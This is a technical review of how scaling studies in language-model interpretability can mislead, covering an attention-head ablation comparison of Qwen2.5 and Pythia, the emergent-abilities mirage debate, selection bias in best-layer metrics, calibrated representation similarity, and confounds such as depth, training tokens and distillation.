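An attention head computes a query for the current token and compares it with a key for each earlier token. The closer the match, the more the head takes from that token's value, which holds the information to be moved. In standard multi-head attention, which Pythia uses, every head has its own keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, a design from *GQA* (2023) in which several query heads share one key-value (KV) head. Each layer has 14 query heads and 2 KV heads in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 12 and 2 in the 1.5-billion model, and 28 and 4 in the 7-billion model.

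Venkatesh compared these three models with three Pythia models on IOI, induction and factual recall. The induction test used 200 sequences of random tokens. The factual test drew on 493 facts with one-token answers, such as the capital of France. The top heads on IOI were as follows:

| Model | Baseline LD | Drop from ablating top head | Drop as share of baseline | Layer of top head | Relative depth |
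|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.290 | 0.108 | 37% | 8 of 12 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.408 | 0.231 | 57% | 12 of 24 | 0.50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.546 | 0.250 | 46% | 16 of 32 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.389 | 0.772 | 198% | 23 of 24 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.368 | 1.860 | 136% | 0 of 28 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.791 | 0.948 | 120% | 0 of 28 | 0 |

A drop above 100% means the ablated model ranks the wrong name above the right one. The next table gives heads-to-80% for all three tasks. For factual recall, Venkatesh used both the facts that each model could recall correctly and a smaller set that every model in the family could recall correctly.

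| Model | Query heads (KV heads) | IOI | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts the family shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 (48) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 (56) | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 (112) | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

On each task, every Qwen model needs fewer ablations than every Pythia model. For induction, the largest Qwen model needs 6, while a Pythia model a fifth of its size needs 22. Venkatesh concludes that attention architecture predicts concentration more reliably than parameter count does. Most large deployed models share keys and values in some way, so they might be easier to analyse than researchers assume. The top heads in the Qwen models also stayed the same whichever facts Venkatesh used, while those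 in the two larger Pythia models changed. Venkatesh considers this stability important for safety monitoring.

As a control, ablating a random head from the middle layers did no damage in Qwen and sometimes improved the score. A separate check confirmed that ablating the top head alone destroyed most or all of the preference for the right name. Venkatesh lists as limitations the narrow range of facts and tasks and the families' differences in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it. The prompts also differed, with Pythia completing sentences and Qwen answering questions. OLMo 1B also uses standard multi-head attention but needs only two heads for induction, so that design does not always produce a diffuse circuit.

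The IOI measurements are uncertain. Gupta and colleagues measured baselines of 4.21 for Pythia-1.4B and 3.95 for Pythia-6.9B, while Venkatesh measured 0.408 and 0.546. For the smaller model, these baselines correspond to odds of about 67 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 in favour of the right name. The two studies used different sentences, but it is unclear why the gap is so large. When the baseline preference is as weak as in Venkatesh's measurements, two or three heads may be enough to reach 80% damage even if the circuit is spread out.

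Venkatesh also scored individual heads on only 20 sentences. In the first table, the drops for the top Qwen heads shrink steadily as model size increases, from 198% of baseline to 136% and then 120%. The separate check on the top heads gives 138%, 175% and 90%, so the drop is largest in the middle-sized model.

Low baseline performance also affects the induction results. Pythia-160M did worse than random guessing on Venkatesh's sequences, so the paper reports no measurable induction circuit. Yet *Spectral Probe-Circuits* found two heads in the same model whose ablation cut accuracy on a similar task from 4.7% to 0.05%. If a model already scores below chance, ablation has no above-chance performance to remove, so it can't reveal the mechanism even if one exists.

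### Counts and shares

Venkatesh describes Pythia's induction circuit as becoming more distributed with scale, because heads-to-80% rises from 22 to 28. But Pythia-1.4B has 384 heads and Pythia-6.9B has 1,024:

22 ÷ 384 = 5.7%

28 ÷ 1,024 = 2.7%.

The number of heads needed for induction grew 1.3-fold, while the total number of heads in the model grew 2.7-fold. Induction is therefore spread over slightly more heads in the larger model, but it is about twice as concentrated when measured as a share of all heads.

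A researcher who has to inspect every head in the circuit needs the count, while one asking whether larger models devote a smaller part of their attention heads to induction needs the share. Either figure can stay constant while the other changes. If a larger model split each head's work evenly among several heads, the count would rise and the share would stay constant. If it kept the same circuit and added heads for other purposes, the count would stay constant and the share would fall. Venkatesh's two models lie between these cases.

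The heads that Gupta and colleagues identified as retrieving names look much more like the first case. They make up between 21% and 28% of all heads in each of the six models, although their number rises about fourfold, from 98 in Pythia-410M to 389 in Pythia-12B.

The measurement procedure can also make the share of specialized heads look constant across model sizes. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports that 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialized work in models from 124 to 410 million parameters. It examined only the 30 top-ranked heads in models with 144 heads and the top 80 in a model with 384, which is 20.8% in both cases. The reported share could not exceed 20.8%, and it would be close to that limit whenever most top-ranked heads fitted a known type. A second method without this limit gave about 18% for two of these models, but 26% for Pythia 1B and 5% for OLMo 1B.

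### The choice of facts

Pythia's factual recall results show how much a trend can depend on the test items. When each model is tested on the facts it knows, heads-to-80% falls from 135 to 36 to 4, and the circuit seems to concentrate sharply. On the 84 facts that all three models know, it falls from 135 to 50, then rises to 93. As a share of each model's heads, this second series falls throughout, from 94% to 13% to 9%.

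The first series compares the models on different questions. The smallest model knew 91 of the facts and the largest knew 357, including many harder ones. Pythia-6.9B favoured the right answer by an average of 0.65 logits on its own set, compared with 1.10 on the shared set. Smaller margins take less damage to overturn, which probably explains part of the difference between 4 heads and 93.

The shared set is the better basis for a trend because it holds the questions constant. But it contains only questions that the smallest model answers correctly, and those are easy for the largest. Results on it may therefore be weak evidence of how large models recall facts that smaller models can't.

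Reaching 80% damage in Pythia-160M required ablating 135 of 144 heads, so it makes little sense to speak of a circuit of heads in that model. Earlier work found that facts are stored mainly in MLPs, which heads-to-80% does not measure.

### What one ablation removes

The comparison between families is flawed because the ablations remove different units. In Qwen2.5, zeroing the values of one KV head disables every query head that shares it, which is six heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and seven in the other two. Venkatesh's rankings show this effect, since the top five IOI heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, all share the second KV head. The top five in each of the other Qwen models also share a KV head.

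Venkatesh attributes the concentration to this sharing, which creates a bottleneck that Pythia lacks. The bottleneck is real, but it means that one ablation removes a whole group of query heads in Qwen and only a single head in Pythia. Reaching 80% damage on IOI required removing 7, 6 and 7 query heads in Qwen and 5, 2 and 3 in Pythia, so Qwen is no more concentrated by that count. Only one query head in each group may matter, but ablating the whole group can't show that.

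For induction, six ablations could disable up to 36 or 42 query heads, or far fewer if several of the six shared a KV head. The gap in factual recall is too large to explain this way, at least on shared facts, where Pythia needs 50 to 135 heads.

*A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026), a study of Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, treats query heads and KV heads as separate units. Venkatesh's comparison could do the same by ablating each query head's output separately in Qwen. Alternatively, it could remove Pythia heads in groups of six or seven from the same layer.

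### Damage at layer 0

In the two larger Qwen models, the top heads for both IOI and factual recall belong to the same KV group in layer 0. Tracking names in a sentence has little in common with recalling the capital of France, so this group may do something that nearly every task needs, which is likely to happen in early layers. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) found that information from previous tokens matters far more in the bottom layers than in the top ones. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, as one would expect if later layers depend on the early layers' output.

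The code-word model in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* shows how general damage can look like damage to a circuit. Ablating the four retrieval heads, all in layer 0, cut accuracy to 15% and raised the loss on ordinary text only from 1.71 to 1.82. Ablating all 16 heads in the layer cut accuracy to 13% but raised the loss to 3.96. The two ablations look almost the same on accuracy alone, although the second did much more damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text. Venkatesh doesn't report the loss on ordinary text after removing the layer-0 group, which would be the simplest test for general damage.

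Zeroing adds to the doubt because it also removes any constant that later layers rely on, as *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) warns. In a possible example from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), removing one bias-like part of an attention layer essentially destroyed performance, probably because that part sets the typical size of activations. Removing the other parts that the circuit used in that layer's output lowered the probability of the right token only from 0.547 to 0.498. If Venkatesh's layer-0 group plays a similar role, replacing its output with an average should do much less damage than zeroing it.

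The paper's controls don't rule this out. The comparison with random heads from the middle layers shows that layer 0 matters more than those layers, but not that its role is specific to the task. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* uses a better control by drawing random heads from the same layers as the circuit, but one draw isn't enough. In Pythia 1B, nine such draws gave accuracies from under 1% to 36%, compared with 4% for the intact model.

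Li and Subramani's results suggest that the problem is common. With one of their two methods, ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. With the other method, the gap was 5.4 points.

The smallest Qwen model differs from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about how. Its table and one sentence of the text give one ablation for factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but another sentence gives eight. Removing all the heads in layer 0 cut accuracy by 36% in this model, compared with 97% and 93% in the larger ones. Its top head for facts was in layer 4.

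Venkatesh describes the change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters as a phase transition in which factual recall collapses to a single bottleneck. The circuit did become more concentrated if eight is the right number, but if the table is right, one ablation was enough at every size and only the location changed. Venkatesh also tested no model between those two sizes, and scoring each answer as right or wrong can make a gradual change look sudden.

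## When the metric produces the trend

The debate over emergence, the apparently sudden appearance of an ability above some model size, centres on whether scoring can create the jump. The debate is about behaviour, but the same arithmetic applies to measures of internal mechanisms.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. In one of their examples, arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On a test of word meaning, GPT-3 still scored no better than chance at 175 billion parameters, while Google's PaLM beat chance at 540 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

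### How smooth improvement can look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring can create the jump. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Within a model family, the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow.
2. The chance of getting each token right therefore rises smoothly.
3. Many benchmarks give credit only if every token of the answer is right, or only if the right option has the highest probability.
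4. This scoring turns a smooth rise into a steep one.
5. Small test sets make low scores look like zero, and with few large models there are hardly any points on the steep part of the curve.

Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets a whole answer of k tokens right with probability

exact match = p^k.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens aren't really independent, but they find the approximation good enough to reproduce the published curves. For answers of ten tokens it gives:

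| Per-token accuracy | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 0.006 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 has little visible effect on exact match, but raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 increases exact match from 0.11 to 0.60. The number of wrong tokens falls linearly as per-token accuracy rises. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 would have about a 90% chance of getting every question wrong, and would then seem to lack the ability.

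Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on longer answers jumped as the models grew. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to correct each answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, every model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^k predicts. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grading.

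Schaeffer and colleagues also created apparent emergence on purpose. The error of small networks that compress and reconstruct images falls smoothly as the networks grow. But if a researcher counts only the images whose error is below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seems to appear suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some of the emergent abilities reported in language models seem to be products of the analysis, not that language models have no emergent abilities.

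Even if the argument is right, exact match remains hard to forecast because it magnifies errors in the predicted per-token accuracy. A researcher who predicts a per-token accuracy of 0.95 when the true value is 0.93 will expect an exact match of 0.60 and observe 0.48.

### Thresholds that remain under continuous metrics

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they considered strict scoring an incomplete explanation, because abilities also seemed to emerge on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to get a long answer exactly right.

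Schaeffer and colleagues answer that multiple-choice grading is itself a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a score Z changes smoothly with scale but the benchmark reports only how often Z exceeds some value. The threshold produces a jump on a single question. A benchmark averages over many questions, though, so its accuracy jumps only if many of them cross the threshold at about the same model size. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, the average rises gradually. The argument therefore requires an assumption about question difficulty for multiple-choice tests that it doesn't require for long answers.

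Son, Ko and Choi (2025) give an example of the long-answer case in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*. Their Korean benchmark has questions that take five to seven steps, such as working out someone's zodiac sign from clues about their age. Models scored near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^25 operations, then improved sharply. Son and colleagues fitted a straight line to the smaller models' accuracy at each step. The lines predicted the five best models' accuracy well at every step but the last, which in the zodiac questions was a simple division. Son and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate over the steps, which would explain the jump without any new ability. That seems plausible, but accumulating errors should bend the curves a little more at each step, and the predictions failed only at the last one. The benchmark also had only 50 questions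 of each type.

Du, Zeng and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on the other side in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and plotted performance against pre-training loss instead of size. On eight of twelve benchmarks, performance improved from the start. On the other four, which were the exam questions of MMLU (English) and C-Eval (Chinese) and a set of maths word problems in both languages, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. Models of different sizes followed the same curve, so the threshold depended on loss rather than size, and a small model could pass it with enough training.

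Du and colleagues then rescored the exam questions with two continuous metrics. The probability of the right answer began to rise at the same threshold. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities and is better when lower, began to improve earlier. Schaeffer and colleagues had used this score to show that emergence disappears in LaMDA, but an improving Brier score doesn't always mean that a model is learning the task. On questions with four options, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though it is no better at picking the right answer. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence that a model has learned something about the task. Du and colleagues suspect that the published LaMDA scores are divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform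 guessing on the four tasks.

This is good evidence that some abilities start to develop only below a certain loss. It is weaker evidence for sudden jumps, because performance climbed gradually after the threshold. Du and colleagues also scored the maths problems only by exact match, so the p^k argument could still explain the threshold on those problems.

Surveys disagree about how much the choice of metric explains. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the mirage argument favourably, while *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) disputes it and cites Du and colleagues. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) also criticise it in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. They point out that if a model answers a sum with 2724 instead of 9724, its answer is one token edit from correct but off by 7,000. They also argue that Schaeffer and colleagues' logarithmic axis hides a rise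 in accuracy from below 10% to nearly 100%.

Berti and colleagues list tasks, including French-to-English translation, on which performance still jumped under metrics that give partial credit. The translation example is weaker than it looks because the usual translation score, BLEU, is also steep. In Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations, it fell sharply when the error rate rose slightly.

Two other studies in the survey reached opposite results. Gu and colleagues (2025) found abrupt transitions in fact memorisation as model size increased, and these appeared in validation loss, a continuous metric. Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks across thousands of public models, but pooling so many models would blur jumps that happen at different sizes in different families. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) adds that the size at which a jump occurs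 can depend on the random seed, even under a continuous metric.

Barez and colleagues conclude that the metric explains some reported cases but not all. They consider it an open question which sudden changes in behaviour reflect changes in mechanism. A real jump in behaviour can occur without a jump in any component. In one controlled experiment they describe, many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect produced a sharp transition. The same can happen in grokking, where a model memorises its training examples and much later suddenly starts to solve new ones. In models trained on modular arithmetic, the circuit for the general solution grew steadily long before test accuracy rose.

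A jump in behaviour is therefore poor evidence of a sudden internal change. Measuring the internals directly is better, but many common internal measures also involve a threshold or a maximum.

### Peak layers and ablation counts

A peak layer is the location of a maximum, and a location can move a long way when the values hardly change. Suppose a researcher trains a probe at five depths in each of three models and gets these AUROCs (the numbers are invented):

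| Relative depth | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.85 | **0.86** |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | **0.87** | **0.86** | 0.85 |

All three models have an early peak and a late one, and no AUROC changed by more than 0.01 between the medium and large models. But the higher peak is at depth 0.9 in the first two models and at 0.1 in the large one, so a plot of peak depth against size would make it look as if the property moved from the last layers to the first.

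Sampling error alone could produce this result. With 100 positive and 100 negative test examples, an AUROC near 0.85 has a standard error of almost 0.03. The AUROCs of two layers tested on the same examples tend to rise and fall together, so the difference between them usually has a smaller standard error, but a gap of 0.01 is still very small.

An average depth, weighted by how far each AUROC is above 0.5, would be more stable, at 0.51, 0.51 and 0.50 for the three models. But it describes a profile with two peaks poorly, because it puts the property in the middle of the network, where the probe does worst.

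In Venkatesh's study, the location of the most important head for indirect object identification (IOI) shifted similarly, from the last layer of the smallest Qwen model to the first layer of the next. We can't tell from the location alone whether the late heads became unimportant or a group of early heads became slightly more important than them. The same question applies to a reported shift in the depth of evaluation awareness, a model's internal signal that it is being tested.

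Heads-to-80% can jump because it depends on a threshold. Suppose that ablating the top three heads removes 81% of performance in one model and 78% in a larger one, and that each further head adds 0.1 percentage points. Heads-to-80% is 3 for the first model and 23 for the second. At a threshold of 75%, both models would need at most three heads. Circuit size can jump for the same reason when researchers look for the smallest circuit that keeps 80% of performance, as Tigges and colleagues did.

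### Plots that separate reorganisation from artefact

To find out whether a jump reflects a real reorganisation, researchers can plot the measurements that the summary number leaves out:

| Plot | If the model reorganised | If the metric made the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Full layer profile for each size, with error bars | The old peak shrinks by much more than the error | Both peaks remain, at nearly equal heights |
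| Early peak minus late peak, against model size | The difference changes abruptly between neighbouring sizes | The difference drifts steadily through zero |
| Damage against number of heads ablated | The curves have different shapes | The curves nearly coincide and are flat around 80% |
| A continuous score against size, with chance level marked | It breaks at the same size as the thresholded score | It changes smoothly through the jump |

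The second plot is probably the most useful for peak layers, but it needs several model sizes around the jump. In the example above, the early peak minus the late peak rises steadily, from −0.03 to −0.01 to 0.01. The change would still be real, and if the drift continued, early layers would eventually matter much more than late ones. But the change would be gradual, and nothing special would have happened between the medium and large models.

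Abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same point are stronger evidence of a real transition than a change in one. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) relies on this argument, reporting simultaneous changes in measures including word length and vocabulary. The agreement is persuasive only if the measures could have changed separately, whereas five measures computed from the same probe would all change abruptly if the probe's output did.

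Ablation is another way to check probe results. If a function really moved to earlier layers, ablating the late layers should damage it much less in the larger model than in the smaller one, and ablating the early layers should damage it more. The researcher would also have to rule out general damage, as with Venkatesh's layer-0 heads.

### The best of many

Metrics can create gradual trends as well as jumps. Larger models have more heads and layers, so a researcher who reports the best-scoring head or layer is choosing from more candidates. The highest score tends to rise with the number of candidates, even if the scores are pure noise.

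If scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.2. The sample sizes of 100 and 1,000 are close to the numbers of attention heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on every head to detect a property that none of the heads represents. With 100 positive and 100 negative test examples, the AUROCs scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best head will score about 0.60 in a model with 100 heads and 0.63 in a model with 1,000. The researcher might wrongly conclude that larger models represent the property more clearly. Scoring the chosen head on new examples would prevent this error, because its expected score would be 0.5 in both models.

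Ablation studies can have the same problem. In Venkatesh's Pythia models, ablating the top IOI head lowered the logit difference 2.3 times as much in the largest model as in the smallest. Choosing from 1,024 heads instead of 144 raises the expected maximum of pure noise by only about 23%, so selection can't explain the increase if the noise is equally large in both models. But the baseline logit difference was 1.9 times as large in the bigger model. If the noise grew in proportion, selection and the larger noise together would also give a 2.3-fold increase. The top heads may still be important, but rankings based on 20 sentences need to be checked on new sentences before they can support a trend.

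### Similarity between models

The same bias affects comparisons between whole models. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they scale, even when some learn from images and others from text. Part of the evidence is that similarity scores between vision and language models rise with model size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that both width and depth can inflate these scores.

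A layer's width is how many numbers its activations contain for each input. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common similarity score, is high when inputs that are similar in one model's activations are also similar in the other's. It runs from 0 to 1, but unrelated activations do not score 0. If two models have width d and their activations on n inputs are independent random numbers, linear CKA is roughly

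d ÷ (n + d).

With 1,024 inputs, the score is about 0.2 at width 256 and 0.8 at width 4,096. Activations in trained models are not independent random numbers, so these values don't apply to them, but Gröger and colleagues find that width also inflates the score in real networks.

Depth matters because researchers usually don't know which layers of two models correspond. They compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. For M pairs of unrelated layers, Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum is at most

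μ + C·σ·√(log M),

where μ is the average chance score, σ describes the spread of the scores and C is a constant. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller than M, but deeper models still tend to get higher scores.

Their correction estimates how high the reported score would be if the models' activations were unrelated. For a vision model and a language model, it works like this:

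1. Collect matched inputs, such as images and their captions, and record every layer's activations in both models.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest score. This is the observed score.
3. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, using the same shuffle for every layer of the language model. The width, the depth and the activations themselves stay the same, and only the matching is lost.
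4. Compute all the similarities again and keep the highest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. Gröger and colleagues used 200 shuffles in their tests on synthetic data.
6. Put the observed score and the shuffled scores in order, and find the value τ at the 95th percentile.
7. Calculate the calibrated score, (observed − τ) ÷ (1 − τ), and replace it with 0 if it is negative.

The calibrated score is 0 if the observed score is at or below τ, and 1 if similarity is perfect. Calibration can reverse a trend. If the observed score rises from 0.50 in a small model to 0.60 in a large one, while τ rises from 0.40 to 0.55, the calibrated score falls from 0.17 to 0.11.

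The shuffled scores have to go through the same selection as the observed score. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the highest result, deeper models still scored higher on random data. Researchers who report a model's best head could shuffle the labels, find the best head again, and repeat this for each model size.

Gröger and colleagues repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison with 1,024 image–text pairs and 204 pairs of models. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another measure of overall geometry, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. Gröger and colleagues describe the global trend as largely gone. The remaining correlations are above zero, but they are weak evidence of a trend because the language models come from only three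 families.

The correlation between capability and nearest-neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85 after calibration. This measure is the fraction of an input's ten nearest neighbours that two models share. Its chance level is 10 ÷ 1,023, or about 1%, whatever the width. A comparison of video and language models gave a similar result. The models became more similar in which inputs they placed close together, but not in how far apart they placed them. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

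The shuffle only tests whether two sets of activations are related at all. If larger models agree more because they both track something superficial, such as how cluttered an image is and how long its caption is, calibration will not remove that trend.

### Vector length and the choice of layer

Width also complicates comparisons between language models and the brain. Researchers usually fit a linear model that predicts brain activity from a language model's activations. Larger models have longer activation vectors, so the linear model has more inputs. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies in which larger models predicted brain activity better. It also describes work by Lin and colleagues, who compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and dimensions. With this control, the advantage of larger models shrank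 or even reversed. Shuffling the inputs would not have controlled for the same thing, because even an untrained network's activations carry information about the text.

The choice of layer can also reverse a trend. People read unexpected words more slowly, so researchers test whether a language model's word probabilities predict reading times. Several studies that used only the last layer found that larger models predicted reading times less well, and some researchers concluded that larger models process language in a less human-like way. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) obtained predictions from every layer of 21 models by applying each model's output step to its intermediate activations. Internal layers of larger models fit the human data at least as well as smaller models did.

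The layers that fit best depend on the human measurement. On one collection of stories, adding predictions from the first fifth of the layers improved the fit to ordinary reading times by 23.6 units of log-likelihood, compared with 7.1 for the last fifth. On a slower task with the same stories, in which people choose between two possible next words, the first fifth improved the fit by 1.6 and the last fifth by 31.8. Researchers who used only the last layer could therefore conclude that larger models match ordinary reading times poorly and miss a good match in earlier layers.

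But reporting the best layer brings back the selection problem. The models in this study have between 6 and 64 layers, so the best fit to the human data is picked from about ten times as many layers in some models as in others. The averages over a fifth of the layers are less affected by this bias. To compare the best layers fairly, researchers could choose each model's layer using some of the texts and test it on the rest.

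## Separating size from everything else that differs

Researchers usually plot a measure of a mechanism against parameter count, but developers rarely change only the parameter count when they make a larger model. If the mechanism depends on something else that changed, the effect of that other change will look like an effect of size.

### What else changes with size

A transformer can grow in depth (more layers) or in width (more numbers per token), and model families often don't keep the two in proportion. Pythia-1B is twice as wide as Pythia-410M but has 16 layers instead of 24. A mechanism that needs many successive steps might therefore be weaker in Pythia-1B, even though it has more than twice as many parameters.

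Depth and width can have quite different effects. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers and tested them on numbers longer than those in training. One-layer models failed this test at every width, although they added numbers of familiar length perfectly. With eight heads per layer, some models succeeded once they had three layers. On a counting task, in one range of sizes, extra width lowered average accuracy and extra depth raised it.

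The amount of training text per parameter also changes with model size. Every Pythia model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which is about 21,000 per parameter for the 14-million-parameter model and 25 for the 12-billion one. Very small models can get worse with long training. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy dropped between training steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size they studied except 410 million, and dropped most in the smallest models. Comparing final checkpoints therefore means comparing small models after their accuracy has dropped with a larger one that had no such drop.

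Google trained its larger Gemma 3 models on more text, but on fewer tokens per parameter. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters trained on 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion tokens respectively, which is about 2,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and about 500 for the largest.

Google also used distillation, in which a model learns to match the probabilities that another model, the teacher, gives to possible next tokens. Some of a distilled model's internal structure may reflect its teacher. Developers can also use distillation during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes six smaller models, including one with 14 billion parameters, that learned from a teacher with 32 or 235 billion. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter assistants therefore differ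 in training method as well as size. Comparing the models before post-training would avoid this problem, if the developer has released them.

### Parameters, compute and loss

Models can be ordered by parameter count or by training compute, which is commonly estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The table below uses figures from *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), which gives its own, higher estimates of compute. All compute is in units of 10^22 operations, and accuracy is averaged over seven tests.

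| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute, simple formula | Compute, *Scaling with Collapse* | Compute including teacher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.0B | 2T | 1.2 | 3.5 | 449 | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2B | 9T | 6.6 | 53 | – | 58.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.3B | 4T | 10 | 17 | 463 | 71.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12.2B | 12T | 88 | 134 | 580 | 77.0% |

Llama-3.2-1B is the second smallest of the four models by parameters, the second largest by the higher of its two compute estimates, and the least accurate. The higher estimate is eight times the lower one and assumes that every token attends over Llama's maximum context of about 131,000 tokens, which probably overstates the compute actually used.

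Counting the teacher's compute makes even more difference. For the Gemma models, *Scaling with Collapse* adds the compute used to run and train the teacher, assuming that training took as much as Gemma-3-27B's. This raises the total for the 1-billion-parameter model about 130-fold, but only about fourfold for the 12-billion-parameter model. The difference in compute between the two models shrinks from 38-fold to 1.3-fold, so a trend that looks gradual when plotted against compute without the teacher would look abrupt with the teacher included.

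Training loss is a third option, and Du and colleagues' results support it for some abilities. Ranking models by loss can give a different order from ranking them by size, because a small model trained for long enough can reach a lower loss than a larger one. But two losses are comparable only if the models predict the same text, split into tokens in the same way. A distilled model's training loss is also different, because it measures how far the model's predictions are from the teacher's.

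Comparing models at equal loss also changes the question. Suppose larger models have stronger induction heads, and these heads lower the loss. Holding loss constant would then remove part of the effect the researcher wanted to measure. *Divide and conquer?* (Nakagawa, Kar and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in animal experiments. If a mother's diet affects both how large her offspring grow and how much they eat, adjusting their food intake for body size can shrink, remove or even reverse the diet's apparent effect.

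### Three kinds of allometry

Biologists have tried to separate body size from everything that goes with it for about a century. Allometry is the study of how the parts and functions of organisms change with size, and it began with the biologist Julian Huxley's work on the claws of growing fiddler crabs. Nakagawa and colleagues distinguish three kinds, each of which has a rough counterpart in language models:

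| Kind of allometry | What biologists compare | Counterpart in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Ontogenetic | One organism at different stages of growth | Checkpoints of one training run |
| Static | Adults of one species | Finished models of different sizes in one family |
| Evolutionary | Different species | Different families |

The analogy with animals fails in several places. A crab gets bigger as it grows, but a model has the same number of parameters at every checkpoint, so its development has to be plotted against training tokens instead of size. Adults of one species usually cover a modest range of sizes and share a body plan, whereas the largest Pythia model has about 860 times as many parameters as the smallest, and Pythia's developers chose a separate layout for each size. In these respects, two models of the same size trained from different seeds are more like two adults of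 one species than Pythia-14M and Pythia-12B are. Species also inherit their traits mostly by descent, while developers freely copy designs, training text and teacher models from other families.

The distinction is still useful because a trend of one kind is weak evidence for a trend of another. A circuit that strengthens throughout training may be no stronger in a larger model. A difference between Pythia and Llama may be unrelated to how Pythia models change as they grow.

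### Slopes within and between groups

The clearest biological example is metabolic rate, the rate at which an organism uses energy. It usually follows a power law, rate = a·(mass)^b. *Variable metabolic scaling breaks the law* (Glazier, 2022) recounts that early comparisons within species, especially of birds and mammals, supported an exponent of about 2/3. Comparisons between species from the 1930s onwards suggested 3/4, known as Kleiber's law. An animal a thousand times heavier than another would use 100 times as much energy under the first exponent and 178 times as much under the second.

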